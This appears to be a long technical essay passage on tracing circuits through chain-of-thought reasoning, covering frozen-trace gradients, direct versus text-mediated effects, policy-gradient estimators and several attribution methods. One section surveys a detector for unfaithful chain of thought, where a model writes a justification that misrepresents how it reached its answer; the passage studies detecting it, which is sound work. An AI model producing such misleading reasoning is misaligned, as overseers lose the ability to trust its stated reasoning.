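The text and the cache count as two routes because circuit discovery studies what would happen if a component had a different value. In an undisturbed run, the text determines everything in the cache. But if a researcher changes the feature at position 50 and the text happens to stay the same, the stored keys and values still differ from those of an ordinary run over that text.

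Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured the two routes separately. They had a model describe two made-up places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. While the model processed and wrote about one of them, they added to its activations a direction that separates pleasant passages from unpleasant ones. They then stopped adding the direction, asked the model to choose a zone, and measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, once with the original cache and once after the model had reread the same text from scratch without the added direction.

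In OLMo-2-32B, the model the researchers studied most closely, the text alone shifted the choice, and stronger steering produced a larger shift. Keeping the original cache shifted the choice further. In another experiment, the model wrote all its descriptions without intervention, and the researchers added the direction only while building the cache. The choice still moved by a similar amount, even though the text was identical in every condition. They found a robust effect through the cache in five of seven models. Both the text and the cache can therefore affect the choice, but the descriptions were short and the interventions were large, so the experiments don't establish how the two effects compare in a long chain of thought.

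*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives some evidence that the stored activations matter in reasoning as well. It reports experiments that patch activations from single tokens of a chain of thought about a school arithmetic problem into a run where the model answers the same problem directly. Sometimes the patched run gave the right answer even though the written chain had gone wrong. So an activation can hold useful information that doesn't lead to a correct answer in the chain. This doesn't show that the original run used that information, and when the chain failed, the run evidently didn't use it well enough.

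Researchers can restrict the analysis to the attention route by freezing the trace. They append it to the question and run the model once over the whole text. Since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, this one pass reproduces the activations of the original 1,000 passes, apart from rounding. A backward pass from the answer's logit then gives a slope for every component at every position. These slopes are correct, but they measure only the direct effect, which is the effect on the answer when the trace's text stays the same. They omit the text-mediated effect, which comes from changing the tokens.

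No attention head reads what the last layer adds to the residual stream, so at any position before the final one, a last-layer component can affect the answer only by changing which token comes next. A frozen-trace gradient holds the sampled tokens fixed, so it gives these components a score of exactly zero at those positions, even if they strongly influence what the model writes. In GPT-2 small, this applies to twelve heads and an MLP block.

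Statisticians have long made the same distinction in mediation analysis. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) gives the example of a younger brother's effect on a first child's education. The brother takes up some of the parents' resources, which is a direct effect. He may also make the parents less likely to have more children, which affects the first child's education indirectly, through family size. To isolate the direct effect, researchers can compare families while holding the number of children fixed, either at a chosen value (the controlled direct effect) or at the value it would have had without the brother (the natural direct effect).

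In a reasoning model, the trace takes the place of family size. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this framework with the question as the cause, the reasoning chain as the mediator and the answer as the outcome. Holding the trace fixed at what the unmodified model generated gives the natural direct effect, and holding it fixed at one a researcher wrote by hand gives the controlled direct effect.

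Mahale, who applies the framework to AI agents, argues that the distinction does not arise inside a single forward pass. Components there also affect the output through later components, but none of those makes a new decision. Patching recomputes everything downstream, so it includes all of these paths, which is why methods built for one forward pass never needed a separate term for the text.

### The gradient of an average outcome

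A single trace has no useful derivative, but the average outcome over all possible traces does. Let *z* be an amount that a researcher adds to some component, so that *z* = 0 is the unmodified model. Let *p*(τ) be the probability that the model writes the trace τ, and *q*(τ) the probability that it then gives the correct answer. Both depend on *z*. The model's overall chance of success is

*J*(*z*) = Σ *p*(τ) *q*(τ)

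where the sum runs over all possible traces. There is no random draw left in this expression. For each fixed trace, *p*(τ) is a product of softmax outputs and *q*(τ) comes from a forward pass over fixed text, so both are smooth in *z*. The product rule gives

d*J*/d*z* = Σ *p*(τ) · ∂*q*(τ)/∂*z* + Σ *q*(τ) · ∂*p*(τ)/∂*z*

The sum containing ∂*q*/∂*z* is the direct effect, averaged over traces. It holds the probability of each trace fixed and includes only changes in how the model answers after that trace. The sum containing ∂*p*/∂*z* is the text-mediated effect. It holds the chance of success after each trace fixed and includes only changes in how likely the traces are.

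Nobody can evaluate these sums in full, because even ten tokens from GPT-2's list allow about 10⁴⁷ different texts. It therefore helps to write both terms as averages over sampled traces. The direct term already has that form. For the other, note that the derivative of log *p* is the derivative of *p* divided by *p*, so ∂*p*/∂*z* = *p* · ∂log *p*/∂*z*. Substituting this gives

d*J*/d*z* = E[ ∂*q*(τ)/∂*z* + *q*(τ) · ∂log *p*(τ)/∂*z* ]

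where E is the average over traces sampled from the model. Schulman and colleagues derive this two-term gradient for any random variable whose distribution depends on a parameter that also enters the outcome directly. They then extend it to whole networks of smooth and random steps. In a chain of thought, log *p*(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual tokens, so every token in the trace contributes its own term.

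Schulman and colleagues call the path from a parameter to an outcome "blocked" when it runs through a random variable. The derivative of anything computed from the sampled value then drops out of the formula, leaving only the value of the outcome. The text-mediated term therefore doesn't require the outcome to be smooth in the tokens, so the outcome can even be a pass or fail from a program that checks the answer. This is useful because, as Li and colleagues note, correctness is a non-differentiable signal. If the answer is a long sampled text, one can count its tokens as part of the trace and use the same formula.

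The gradient describes the model's behaviour on a question, averaged over everything it might have written, so it doesn't explain why one particular trace came out as it did. People already use such gradients to understand random systems. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists explanation among their main uses, along with optimization. In its example from finance, the value of a stock option is an average over the stock's random future prices, and traders measure their risk using the gradient of that average with respect to today's price.

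### One token, worked through

Suppose the model writes a single reasoning token before it answers the question about Mary and John. Token A starts sound reasoning about who is giving the drink, and token B starts confused reasoning. Let P(A) be the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), which equals 0.5 at *z* = 0. The chance of a correct answer is 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B, and each rises by 0.02 per unit of *z* because attention can carry the component's effect to later heads.

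At *z* = 0, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The slope of the sigmoid there is 0.25, so P(A) rises by 0.25 per unit of *z* and P(B) falls by the same amount. The two terms are:

- text-mediated: 0.25 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175
- direct: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02

The total slope is 0.195. A gradient on a frozen trace gives 0.02, about a tenth of that, whether the trace is A or B. Averaging it over a million traces would still give 0.02, because the error is systematic.

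We can see where the rest comes from by raising *z* to 0.1 and keeping the random draws the same. P(A) rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. Out of 1,000 draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 975 give the same token as before, and each of these gains 0.002 in its chance of success. The other 25 switch from B to A and gain about 0.702 each. The unchanged traces contribute 975 × 0.002 = 1.95 and the switched ones 25 × 0.702 = 17.55, for a total of 19.5, or 0.0195 per draw. Dividing by the 0.1 change in *z* gives 0.195 again. The switched traces account for 90% of the effect but only one draw in forty, so a single trace most likely shows none of their contribution.

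The formula with log-probabilities gives the same result. At *z* = 0, the slope of log P(A) is 0.5 and the slope of log P(B) is −0.5. A trace with A therefore contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the text-mediated term, and a trace with B contributes 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10. The average of these contributions is 0.175, though neither is close to that value. Estimating the term from a limited number of long traces is harder because contributions can vary greatly between traces.

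Sampling removes only one factor of the product 0.25 × 0.7. Ordinary backpropagation through one forward pass still provides the 0.25, which is the slope of a token's probability with respect to a component. The missing 0.7 is the difference between how well the model does after A and after B, and finding it requires information about what happens after each token.

The figure of a tenth is part of this example and is not an estimate for real models. If the two tokens were different wordings of the same thought, the chance of success would be the same after either, and the text-mediated term would be zero. But a component has many opportunities to change the text in a long trace. If an intervention changes each token with a probability of 0.1%, about 63% of 1,000-token traces will change somewhere, although many of those changes won't matter.

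Choosing a circuit requires only a ranking of components, but the omission can change that ranking because it doesn't shrink all scores by the same factor. For example, another component might raise the chance of success by 0.05 per unit after either token and have no influence on which token is sampled. Its total effect is 0.05, all of it direct. The frozen-trace gradient gives this component 0.05 and the one in the earlier example 0.02, so it ranks this one higher, although this one's total effect is about a quarter as large.

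Holding sampled tokens fixed can even give a feature's estimated effect the wrong sign. A feature might make the model more confident in a correct answer but less likely to write "let me check", and so less likely to catch its mistakes. In Mahale's toy chain of decisions, an early step has a direct effect of −0.10 on the outcome and an effect of +0.40 through a later step, for a total of +0.30. Holding the later step fixed would make the early step look harmful. These numbers come from a simulation with a known structure, but Mahale argues that direct and indirect effects commonly oppose each other in systems with a checking stage. Many chains of thought contain such a stage.

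### When the direct effect is the right quantity

Some questions are about how a model uses text that already exists. For example, if a trace ends with "so the answer is 42" and the model then outputs 42, we might ask which attention heads copied the number. Other traces the model might have written don't matter here, so a gradient on the frozen trace measures each head's contribution, subject to the usual errors of a linear approximation.

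The same is true of a single token in the middle of a trace. If a researcher wants to know why "Wait" was a likely continuation at position 812, the outcome is a logit. No token is sampled between that logit and the components at the position that produced it, so their direct effect is their whole effect. Components at earlier positions could also have changed the text leading up to "Wait", and an analysis that holds the trace fixed omits that effect. Omitting it is correct if the question is how the model arrived at "Wait" from the text actually in the trace.

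Direct effects can also help test whether a model relies on its written reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* changes the question while keeping the reasoning chain fixed. If the answer changes, the model is taking information straight from the question. The test must exclude text-mediated effects because it is meant to measure how much information bypasses the text.

A frozen trace is less trustworthy when the intervention is large. In another of Mahale's toy chains, a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. Changing the earlier step while keeping the later one at its old value gives a sequence that the system would produce only about 10% of the time. Similarly, replacing an important activation can leave the model with a trace it would rarely have generated. An infinitesimal change avoids this problem because it barely alters the trace's probability. But attribution patching multiplies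 the slope by the full difference between two activations, so its score estimates the effect of a large intervention with that unlikely trace held fixed.

A component that makes the model start with the right plan, notice a mistake or try a second method helps mainly by changing what the model writes. The direct effect is measured with the text held fixed, so it leaves out most of that contribution and is the wrong quantity for identifying which components make a model good at solving problems by reasoning.

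## Why has circuit discovery stayed within single forward passes?

Blocked gradients are not the whole explanation, because methods that don't use gradients mostly haven't moved on to chains of thought either. ACDC only runs the model and swaps values, but Conmy and colleagues tested it mainly on tasks that end in one predicted token. Information flow routes also explain a single prediction. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use neither gradients nor interventions. They process the answer token on its own to get the directions that would produce it, then look for components that line up with those directions. This worked about as well as gradient-based methods in four model families, but on tasks with very short answers: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and multiple-choice questions.

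This doesn't refute Garriga-Alonso, because methods without gradients need far more compute when they have to go through sampled text. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and removing one feature lowers that to 45%. Seeing the drop clearly takes about 400 rollouts with the feature removed, for a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. At 5,000 tokens each, that makes 2 million forward passes for one feature, whereas exact patching of a single prediction takes one. Nobody could do this for a million features. But testing a few dozen attention heads in a small model is feasible, so there must be other reasons too.

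Timing is probably one reason. Researchers settled on the standard tasks in 2022 and 2023, when they usually studied GPT-2 small. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, came out in 2024. GPT-2 small doesn't write useful chains of thought, so researchers had none to explain in the model they understood best.

### Five difficulties

The ICLR 2026 slides for *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2026) list five things that make reasoning models hard to interpret: serial depth, stochasticity, discreteness, non-differentiability and the unit of analysis. Two of the presenters, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, worked on ACDC and attribution patching, so they know what those methods need.

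Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. In one pass through GPT-2 small, a route from input to output goes through at most twelve attention layers and twelve MLPs. Each sampled token is fed back into the first layer, so over a 5,000-token trace a route can go through the same layers thousands of times.

Because sampling is random, one question leads to many traces, and a circuit for "solving this problem" would have to account for all of them. Tokens are also discrete, which causes the zero slopes but also matters for methods that don't use gradients. A researcher can blend two activations to get a value in between, but can't do the same with the texts "John is the one giving" and "There are two people".

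The slides put a question mark after "unit of analysis". In a single pass, the candidates are heads, neurons and features. In a trace, they could also be tokens, sentences or whole stages of the argument. Macar and colleagues favour sentences, which they see as playing the role that activations play in a single pass.

A good estimate of the gradient of the average outcome would deal with three of these difficulties, since it averages over traces and doesn't need the outcome to be smooth in the tokens. It would not address serial depth or the choice of unit, so a researcher could have a correct score for every feature at every position and still not know how to turn the scores into an explanation.

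### Prompts line up, traces don't

Circuit discovery also needs comparable examples. Rai and colleagues describe the common workflow as averaging an edge's scores over many prompts. This only makes sense if the edge has the same function in every prompt, but an edge can have different functions at different positions.

Most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions, then include or exclude the edge at every position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors this causes. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, although it has a large effect at both. And an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

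To see how common these errors are, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification twice, once with scores able to cancel across positions and once without. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same method was used on different subsets of the data. The test for exaggerated importance gave similar figures, 17.5% and 3.6%. These prompts are only a sentence or two long. In a 5,000-token trace, small effects would have many more positions over which to add up.

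Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores an edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions. For example, a head at position 14 can read a key and a value from position 5, so each gets its own edge. To score an edge between positions, PEAP swaps in the corrupted key or value, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in that output by the slope of the output measure. On the task of naming a later year, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as position-blind ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

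This works directly only if the prompts match token by token. "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" keeps the same layout when the year changes, but replacing "war" with the two-word "Black Plague" shifts every later token. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of labelled spans such as "subject" that every example shares. They add up an edge's scores within each span and then average over examples, so "war" and "Black Plague" count as the same position. A language model can write the schema and label the examples, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas.

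A schema still assumes that the spans come in the same order in every example, but two traces for the same question may not even have the same spans. One might begin by working out who is giving the drink, while another lists the people, makes a guess and then checks it. It's hard to say which position in the second trace corresponds to position 40 in the first.

The same problem arises before any averaging, with a single pair of runs. Attribution patching needs *h*′ − *h*, the change in a component's activation between the two runs. If the corrupted run produces different text, *h*′ at position 40 belongs to an unrelated word, and the difference means very little. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each activation with zero or an average, which needs no second trace. They can also keep the trace and change only the question, but the reasoning in the trace then doesn't fit the new question.

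The size of the graph is another obstacle. GPT-2 small can read only 1,024 tokens, but a similar network with 32,491 edges at each position would have about 162 million edges over 5,000 tokens. One key edge and one value edge for each head and pair of positions would add another 3.6 billion. Gradients make it feasible to score these edges, but someone would still have to interpret the result, and the graph leaves out the routes through sampled tokens.

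The blocked gradient is therefore an obstacle, but probably not the first one a researcher would meet. Anyone looking for the circuit behind a whole chain of thought has to decide what to measure, what to compare the trace with and what counts as a part of the circuit before a gradient is useful. Several groups have frozen the trace, which settles most of these choices because it fixes the text, its length and the target token.

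### An attribution graph for each step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a wrong step in a chain of thought looks different inside the model from a correct one. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes out its working when asked. They avoided reasoning models because search and backtracking could obscure what happens in a single step, not because of any problem with gradients.

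Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification or CRV, has four stages:

1. They train a transcoder for each MLP block and put it in the block's place.
2. For each step of the chain, they build an attribution graph by working backwards from the logits to the features and tokens that contributed most.
3. They prune the graph, for example to the parts that carry 80% of the influence on the logits, and describe what is left with a fixed list of numbers. These include how many features are active, how strong and how influential they are, which layers they are in and how densely they connect.
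4. They train a standard classifier (gradient-boosted decision trees) to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A program could check the steps from the first two sources. For GSM8K, a larger model labeled each step, and the researchers reviewed many of the labels by hand.

Zhao and colleagues measure success mainly by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares their results, in per cent, with those of the best method that used only the model's output probabilities or raw activations.

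| Tested on | Best other method | CRV trained on Boolean | CRV trained on arithmetic | CRV trained on GSM8K | CRV trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 69.6 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

When CRV trained and tested on the same kind of problem, it beat every other method. But a classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the best of the simpler methods, although GSM8K problems also involve arithmetic, and some other transfers scored below chance. Training on all the kinds of problem together restored most of the performance, except on the Boolean problems. So the graphs contain information about errors, but the classifier seems to learn what errors look like in one kind of task rather than in general.

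It would also raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would have to flag about 80% of the correct ones in GSM8K and 37% in arithmetic. The shape of the graph mattered less than the strength and influence of individual features. Leaving out the measures of connectivity lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out the feature measures lowered it to 88.3.

The most interesting result for analyzing whole traces is an intervention that corrected a model's arithmetic mistake. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98. The graph for that step contained a highly active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake, set this feature to zero and let the model continue. It wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached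 the right answer, 147.

Because this feature is in the last layer, a gradient from the final answer over the frozen trace would have given it a score of zero. CRV found it because the graph started from the step with the mistake. The researchers then intervened on the feature and measured its effect through the text, which was possible because the model was free to write something else. But they had to know which step to look at, and they report only one other such correction, which they made by strengthening a feature instead of removing it. They also describe CRV as too computationally intensive for everyday checking.

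### Comparing the circuits with the written reasoning

A chain of thought can be correct and still misrepresent how the model got its answer. The model might reach an answer immediately and then write a justification for it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to look for such cases. Its detector, CIE-Scorer, compares a sequence of circuits with a representation of the written sentences and treats a poor match as a sign of unfaithfulness.

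To save computation, the method traces only a few tokens per sentence. It drops tokens the model predicted with near certainty. It replaces each of the others with a different token, has the model regenerate the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. Tokens whose replacement causes large changes go into the circuit, and tokens the model predicted with less certainty get a bonus in this selection. The attribution graph starts from the last selected token and includes only features at the selected positions.

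A small neural network then turns each sentence's circuit into a vector. To get a vector for the written sentence, CIE-Scorer averages the model's layer-15 activations over it. It makes each of the two lists of vectors into a graph by linking every sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors. The score is the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the graphs, which is the smallest total mismatch over all ways of matching their sentences. The mismatch is larger when matched sentences have different vectors, or when two sentences are linked in one graph but their partners are not linked in the other.

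Shen and colleagues trained and tested their method on traces from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Its accuracy was 69% on logic questions, where the best earlier method reached 57.5%, and 78% on questions about common misconceptions, where CRV reached 68%. Accuracy was 77% on one of the algebra and biology datasets and 78% on the other, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is which. On the logic questions, the method's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 60.8, only slightly above the 59.4 of a language model acting as judge. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, while tracing only selected tokens cut peak memory by about half.

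Transfer was again uneven. A detector trained on the biology questions did as well by F1 on the logic questions as a detector trained on the logic questions themselves, but F1 fell by more than half in most transfers to or from algebra.

Both sides of CIE-Scorer's comparison come from the model's own activations. Training pulls them together for traces that people called faithful and pushes them apart for the rest, so the distance between them is a learned score for resembling the labelled examples. The labels come from signs that a reader can observe and can't confirm what the model was doing internally, so the score doesn't show that the model thought one thing and wrote another. Apart from the short rewrites that select the tokens, the method works on a fixed trace, so a high score also doesn't identify a feature that led the model to write a misleading justification.

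### Working back from the answer

CRV and CIE-Scorer both build a separate graph for each step. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) joins such graphs together. It traces the answer token back to the earlier tokens that contributed to it. If the model wrote any of those tokens itself, the method builds a new attribution graph for each one, and repeats this until only question tokens are left. It then merges all the graphs into one, which records that a dependency exists but not its strength.

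In one example, Dai and colleagues trace the answer, 14, back to number-related tokens in the chain, to 30 and 28 copied from the question, and to the "=" sign that helped to produce the digit 1. In an earlier paper, *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025), Dai, Lo and colleagues applied the same kind of tracing to a small model that finds paths through a network of numbered points, but they explained one point of the path at a time.

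GraphGhost does cover two small "distilled" versions of DeepSeek's R1, which were trained on the reasoning model's output. It is slow, taking half an hour to three hours per example on one H200 processor, depending on the length of the reasoning. Its accuracy also depends on the accuracy of every local graph. If one leaves out a token that mattered, the method never follows that branch. Dai and colleagues acknowledge missing and spurious edges as a limitation.

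They tested the graphs by muting nodes, which means setting a token's activations at one layer to zero while the model writes. In a problem about crayons, the model had wrongly counted eight scissors and answered 19. When they muted the full stop at layer 25, the model wrote a new sentence beginning with "So" and reached the right answer, 17. In Qwen3-0.6B, muting one of the ten highest-ranked nodes changed the output 58% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the next ten. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were closer, at 28% and 25%.

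The largest effect in Qwen3-0.6B came from zeroing the activations at every space token in layer 27, apparently the last layer, which changed 97% of outputs. If it is the last layer, zeroing a space's activations can affect anything after the next token only by changing the text. The result may be weak evidence about reasoning, however, because such a crude intervention could disrupt almost any writing. A change in the output shows that a node matters to the model's text, but not that it has the role the graph assigns to it.

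### Following credit through generated tokens

Another group of methods scores only tokens, not internal features. These methods are not circuit discovery, but they also have to trace an answer back through a long chain of reasoning, and they are much faster. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, found that when the reasoning is long, older tools become extremely slow and tend to attribute the answer to the model's own working instead of the question that prompted it.

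Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, scores a whole span of output at once instead of token by token. It then passes the credit assigned to reasoning tokens back to the earlier tokens that influenced them. For example, if most of the credit for the answer "Mary" goes to the phrase "the other person must be Mary" in the trace, the next round treats that phrase as the output to explain and might give most of its credit to "Mary and John" in the question. They report that FlashTrace is over 130 times faster than existing methods, and that even one such round makes the scores more faithful.

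FlashTrace stops after a limited number of rounds. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, add up all the routes at once, in models that answer questions about images. Their method, VTRACE, begins with a table *W* that has an entry for every pair of tokens. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ measures how much of what attention adds at token *j* points in the same direction as what token *i* contributed. They divide the table by its largest entry and choose a factor γ that sets how much longer routes count. The total credit is

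*R* = γ*W* + γ²*W*² + γ³*W*³ + … = (*I* − γ*W*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Each entry of *W*² adds up the routes with one token in between, each entry of *W*³ those with two, and so on. Tokens only receive credit from earlier ones, so the sum ends by itself and one matrix calculation gives the exact total.

For example, suppose a question word has a weight of 0.1 on the answer and 0.8 on a reasoning word, which has a weight of 1 on the answer. With γ = 0.5, the direct route gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the indirect one gives 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so most of the question word's credit comes through the reasoning. In one of Yuan and colleagues' images, the important evidence is a police officer's cap. Scoring only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd.

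Related methods build the same kind of token graph differently. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) record how much each generated piece depends on the prompt and on every earlier piece, and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) present FlowTracer, which treats attention as a network that carries information to the answer. The method requires the answer to be in one place in the text, and they don't claim that attention fully explains reasoning.

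*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the idea to conversations, tracing a reply back turn by turn. On one benchmark, this raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87%. It also raised the share from 40% to 77% for a scorer that only compares the meanings of texts, so part of the benefit comes from following the text rather than from analyzing the model's internals.

The usual test of these scores is to delete the input tokens with the highest scores and check how quickly the probability of the model's original response falls. By this test, VTRACE beat seven other methods on six image benchmarks. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes its scores directly from this kind of change. It masks the chosen input tokens, measures how much the log-probability of the response changes, and divides that change exactly among the tokens. To do this, it uses the slope between the masked and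 unmasked runs at each operation instead of the slope at one point. DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on the deletion test in 10 of 13 tasks.

The attribution and the deletion test both hold the response fixed, so the test measures which words support this response, not which words lead the model to this answer. Deleting one word might make the original trace a thousand times less likely because the model would now phrase its working differently, but leave the answer unchanged. Deleting another might barely affect the trace's overall probability but change the one choice on which the answer depends. The deletion test ranks the first word above the second, even though only the second changes the answer.

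### Why chaining the explanations isn't enough

GraphGhost and VTRACE join local explanations. Treating the result as the text-mediated effect assumes that if a feature helped produce a token and the token helped produce the answer, the feature helped produce the answer through that token.

A chained method cannot measure the link from the token to the answer. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, an attribution graph for the moment of choice can estimate the component's influence on the probability of A (0.25). But no analysis of a trace containing A can give the difference in success rate between the two tokens (0.7), because the model never wrote what would have followed B. A chained method substitutes another measure, such as how strongly later positions attended to A, which can be large even if B would have led to the same answer.

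In a trace that begins "John is the one giving, so the other person must be Mary", a frozen-trace analysis can find the features that made "John" a likely first word and the heads that later attend to it to produce "Mary". Both findings may be correct. But if the model had begun with "There are two people in the sentence", it would probably still have answered "Mary". In that case, the features that led to the original opening would have had almost no effect on the answer, even if every link in the graph were strong.

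## Can a gradient be estimated through sampled text?

A researcher needs more than one trace to see what follows different openings. If the model answers the question about Mary and John a hundred times, the traces will begin in different ways, and the researcher can record which ones end in the right answer. The score-function estimator combines this record with gradients from ordinary forward passes. Developers already use this method, called REINFORCE or the policy gradient, to adjust the weights of reasoning models. Garriga-Alonso proposes using it to score components.

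### Deriving the estimator

Let *R*(τ) be the outcome of a trace, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As before, *p*(τ) is the probability of the trace, *z* is an amount added to some component, and *J*(*z*) is the average outcome. If *R* depends only on the text, only the text-mediated term of the earlier formula remains:

d*J*/d*z* = Σ *R*(τ) · ∂*p*(τ)/∂*z*

The identity ∂*p*/∂*z* = *p* · ∂log *p*/∂*z* again turns this sum over every possible text into an average over sampled ones:

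d*J*/d*z* = Σ *p*(τ) *R*(τ) · ∂log *p*(τ)/∂*z* = E[ *R*(τ) · ∂log *p*(τ)/∂*z* ]

A researcher can estimate the gradient of the expected outcome by drawing *N* traces, multiplying each outcome by the gradient of that trace's log-probability (the score), and averaging the products.

Mohamed and colleagues trace the method to several groups in the 1960s. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Williams developed it for neural networks with random outputs and named it REINFORCE. He also covered networks that run for several steps and receive one reward at the end. Copying such a network once per step turns it into a single larger network, and the score becomes a sum over the steps. A chain of thought has the same structure, with one step per token.

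The estimator measures how the score correlates with the outcome. A trace has a positive score if raising *z* would make that trace more likely. If successful traces tend to have higher scores than failed ones, raising *z* makes success more likely. Mohamed and colleagues show that the gradient is exactly the covariance between the outcome and the score.

The formula contains no derivative of *R*, so the outcome can be pass or fail. But Schulman and colleagues note that the probabilities must be continuous in *z*.

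That condition can fail. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. Its average is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 because it doesn't account for the new values that become possible as θ rises. A similar error could arise when text-generation software discards all but the most probable tokens before drawing one. A small change to a component can then push a token over the cut-off, making its probability jump from zero. Drawing from the full softmax avoids the problem because every token has a nonzero probability.

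### One backward pass per trace

To compute the scores, the researcher feeds a finished trace back to the model and reads off the log-probability of each sampled token at its position. These sum to log *p*(τ). The researcher multiplies the sum by the outcome, treated as a constant, and runs one backward pass from the result. As in attribution patching, this gives the slopes for all components at once.

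Williams had already combined the two techniques in this way, using REINFORCE for the random outputs and backpropagation for the deterministic units behind them. Schulman and colleagues generalised the method to any mixture of smooth and random steps. They call the number at the start of the backward pass a surrogate loss. Its gradient is correct on average, although its value has no particular meaning.

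The forward pass is the same as in a frozen-trace analysis, but the backward pass starts from the log-probability of every sampled token instead of only the answer's logit. A last-layer component that influences the wording therefore gets a nonzero score. At each position, the slope of the log-probability is 1 − *p* for the sampled token's logit, where *p* is that token's probability, and −*q* for the logit of any other token with probability *q*. A token sampled at 99% probability thus contributes very little compared with one sampled at 50%.

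Most of the computation goes into generating the text. A hundred traces of 5,000 tokens take 500,000 forward passes to generate and a hundred backward passes to score, regardless of how many components the researcher scores.

### Combining policy gradients with EAP-IG

In *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, Garriga-Alonso combines this estimator with EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path from the corrupted model to the clean one. As before, each edge *j* has a number *z*ⱼ that mixes its clean value (at 1) with its corrupted value (at 0). Let *H*_z be the model with this mixture on every edge. The quantity to explain is the average loss

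*L*(*z*) = E[ *D* ]

over traces sampled from *H*_z, where *D* compares the mixed model's behaviour with the original's. The procedure is:

1. Set all the *z*'s to the same value, such as 0.4.
2. Sample a batch of traces from the mixed model.
3. For each trace, compute the loss *D* and the gradient of the trace's log-probability with respect to every *z*ⱼ, then multiply them.
4. Average over the traces.
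5. Repeat for several values of *z* between 0 and 1, and average the results.

The traces have to come from the mixed model, because *L*(*z*) describes what that model would write. Traces from the unmodified model come from the wrong distribution unless *z* = 1.

Each edge also needs a corrupted value at every position, including the positions of tokens that the model has just written. Garriga-Alonso builds the corrupted text alongside the clean text. The model reads the clean and corrupted prompts together, mixes their activations and produces a token. The software appends that token to the clean text and a corrupted version of it to the corrupted text, then repeats the process. The two texts always have the same length, and each corrupted token comes from the clean token at the same position. This avoids comparing a token with an unrelated one that happens to occupy the same position in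 another trace.

He leaves open how to corrupt a generated token. Swapping names works for Mary and John: "John is the one giving" becomes "Mary is the one giving". How to corrupt arithmetic is less clear. If the corrupted prompt changes a 3 to a 5, the working "3 + 4 = 7" should become "5 + 4 = 9". A rule that alters one token at a time would have to account for the 7 depending on the 3, and it would have no good replacement when the new result takes more tokens to write. Random replacements are easy to generate, but the scores would then measure each edge against nonsense. The choice of corruption already affects circuits for single predictions, and each trace would require thousands of these choices.

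Intermediate values of *z* may also cause problems. In ordinary EAP-IG, a model with half-corrupted activations makes only one prediction, but here it continues from its own half-corrupted output, so small errors can accumulate until the text is incoherent. If the success rate rises from zero to its normal level between *z* = 0.85 and *z* = 0.95, gradients taken at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 will miss nearly all of the rise. More points would help, but each needs its own batch of traces.

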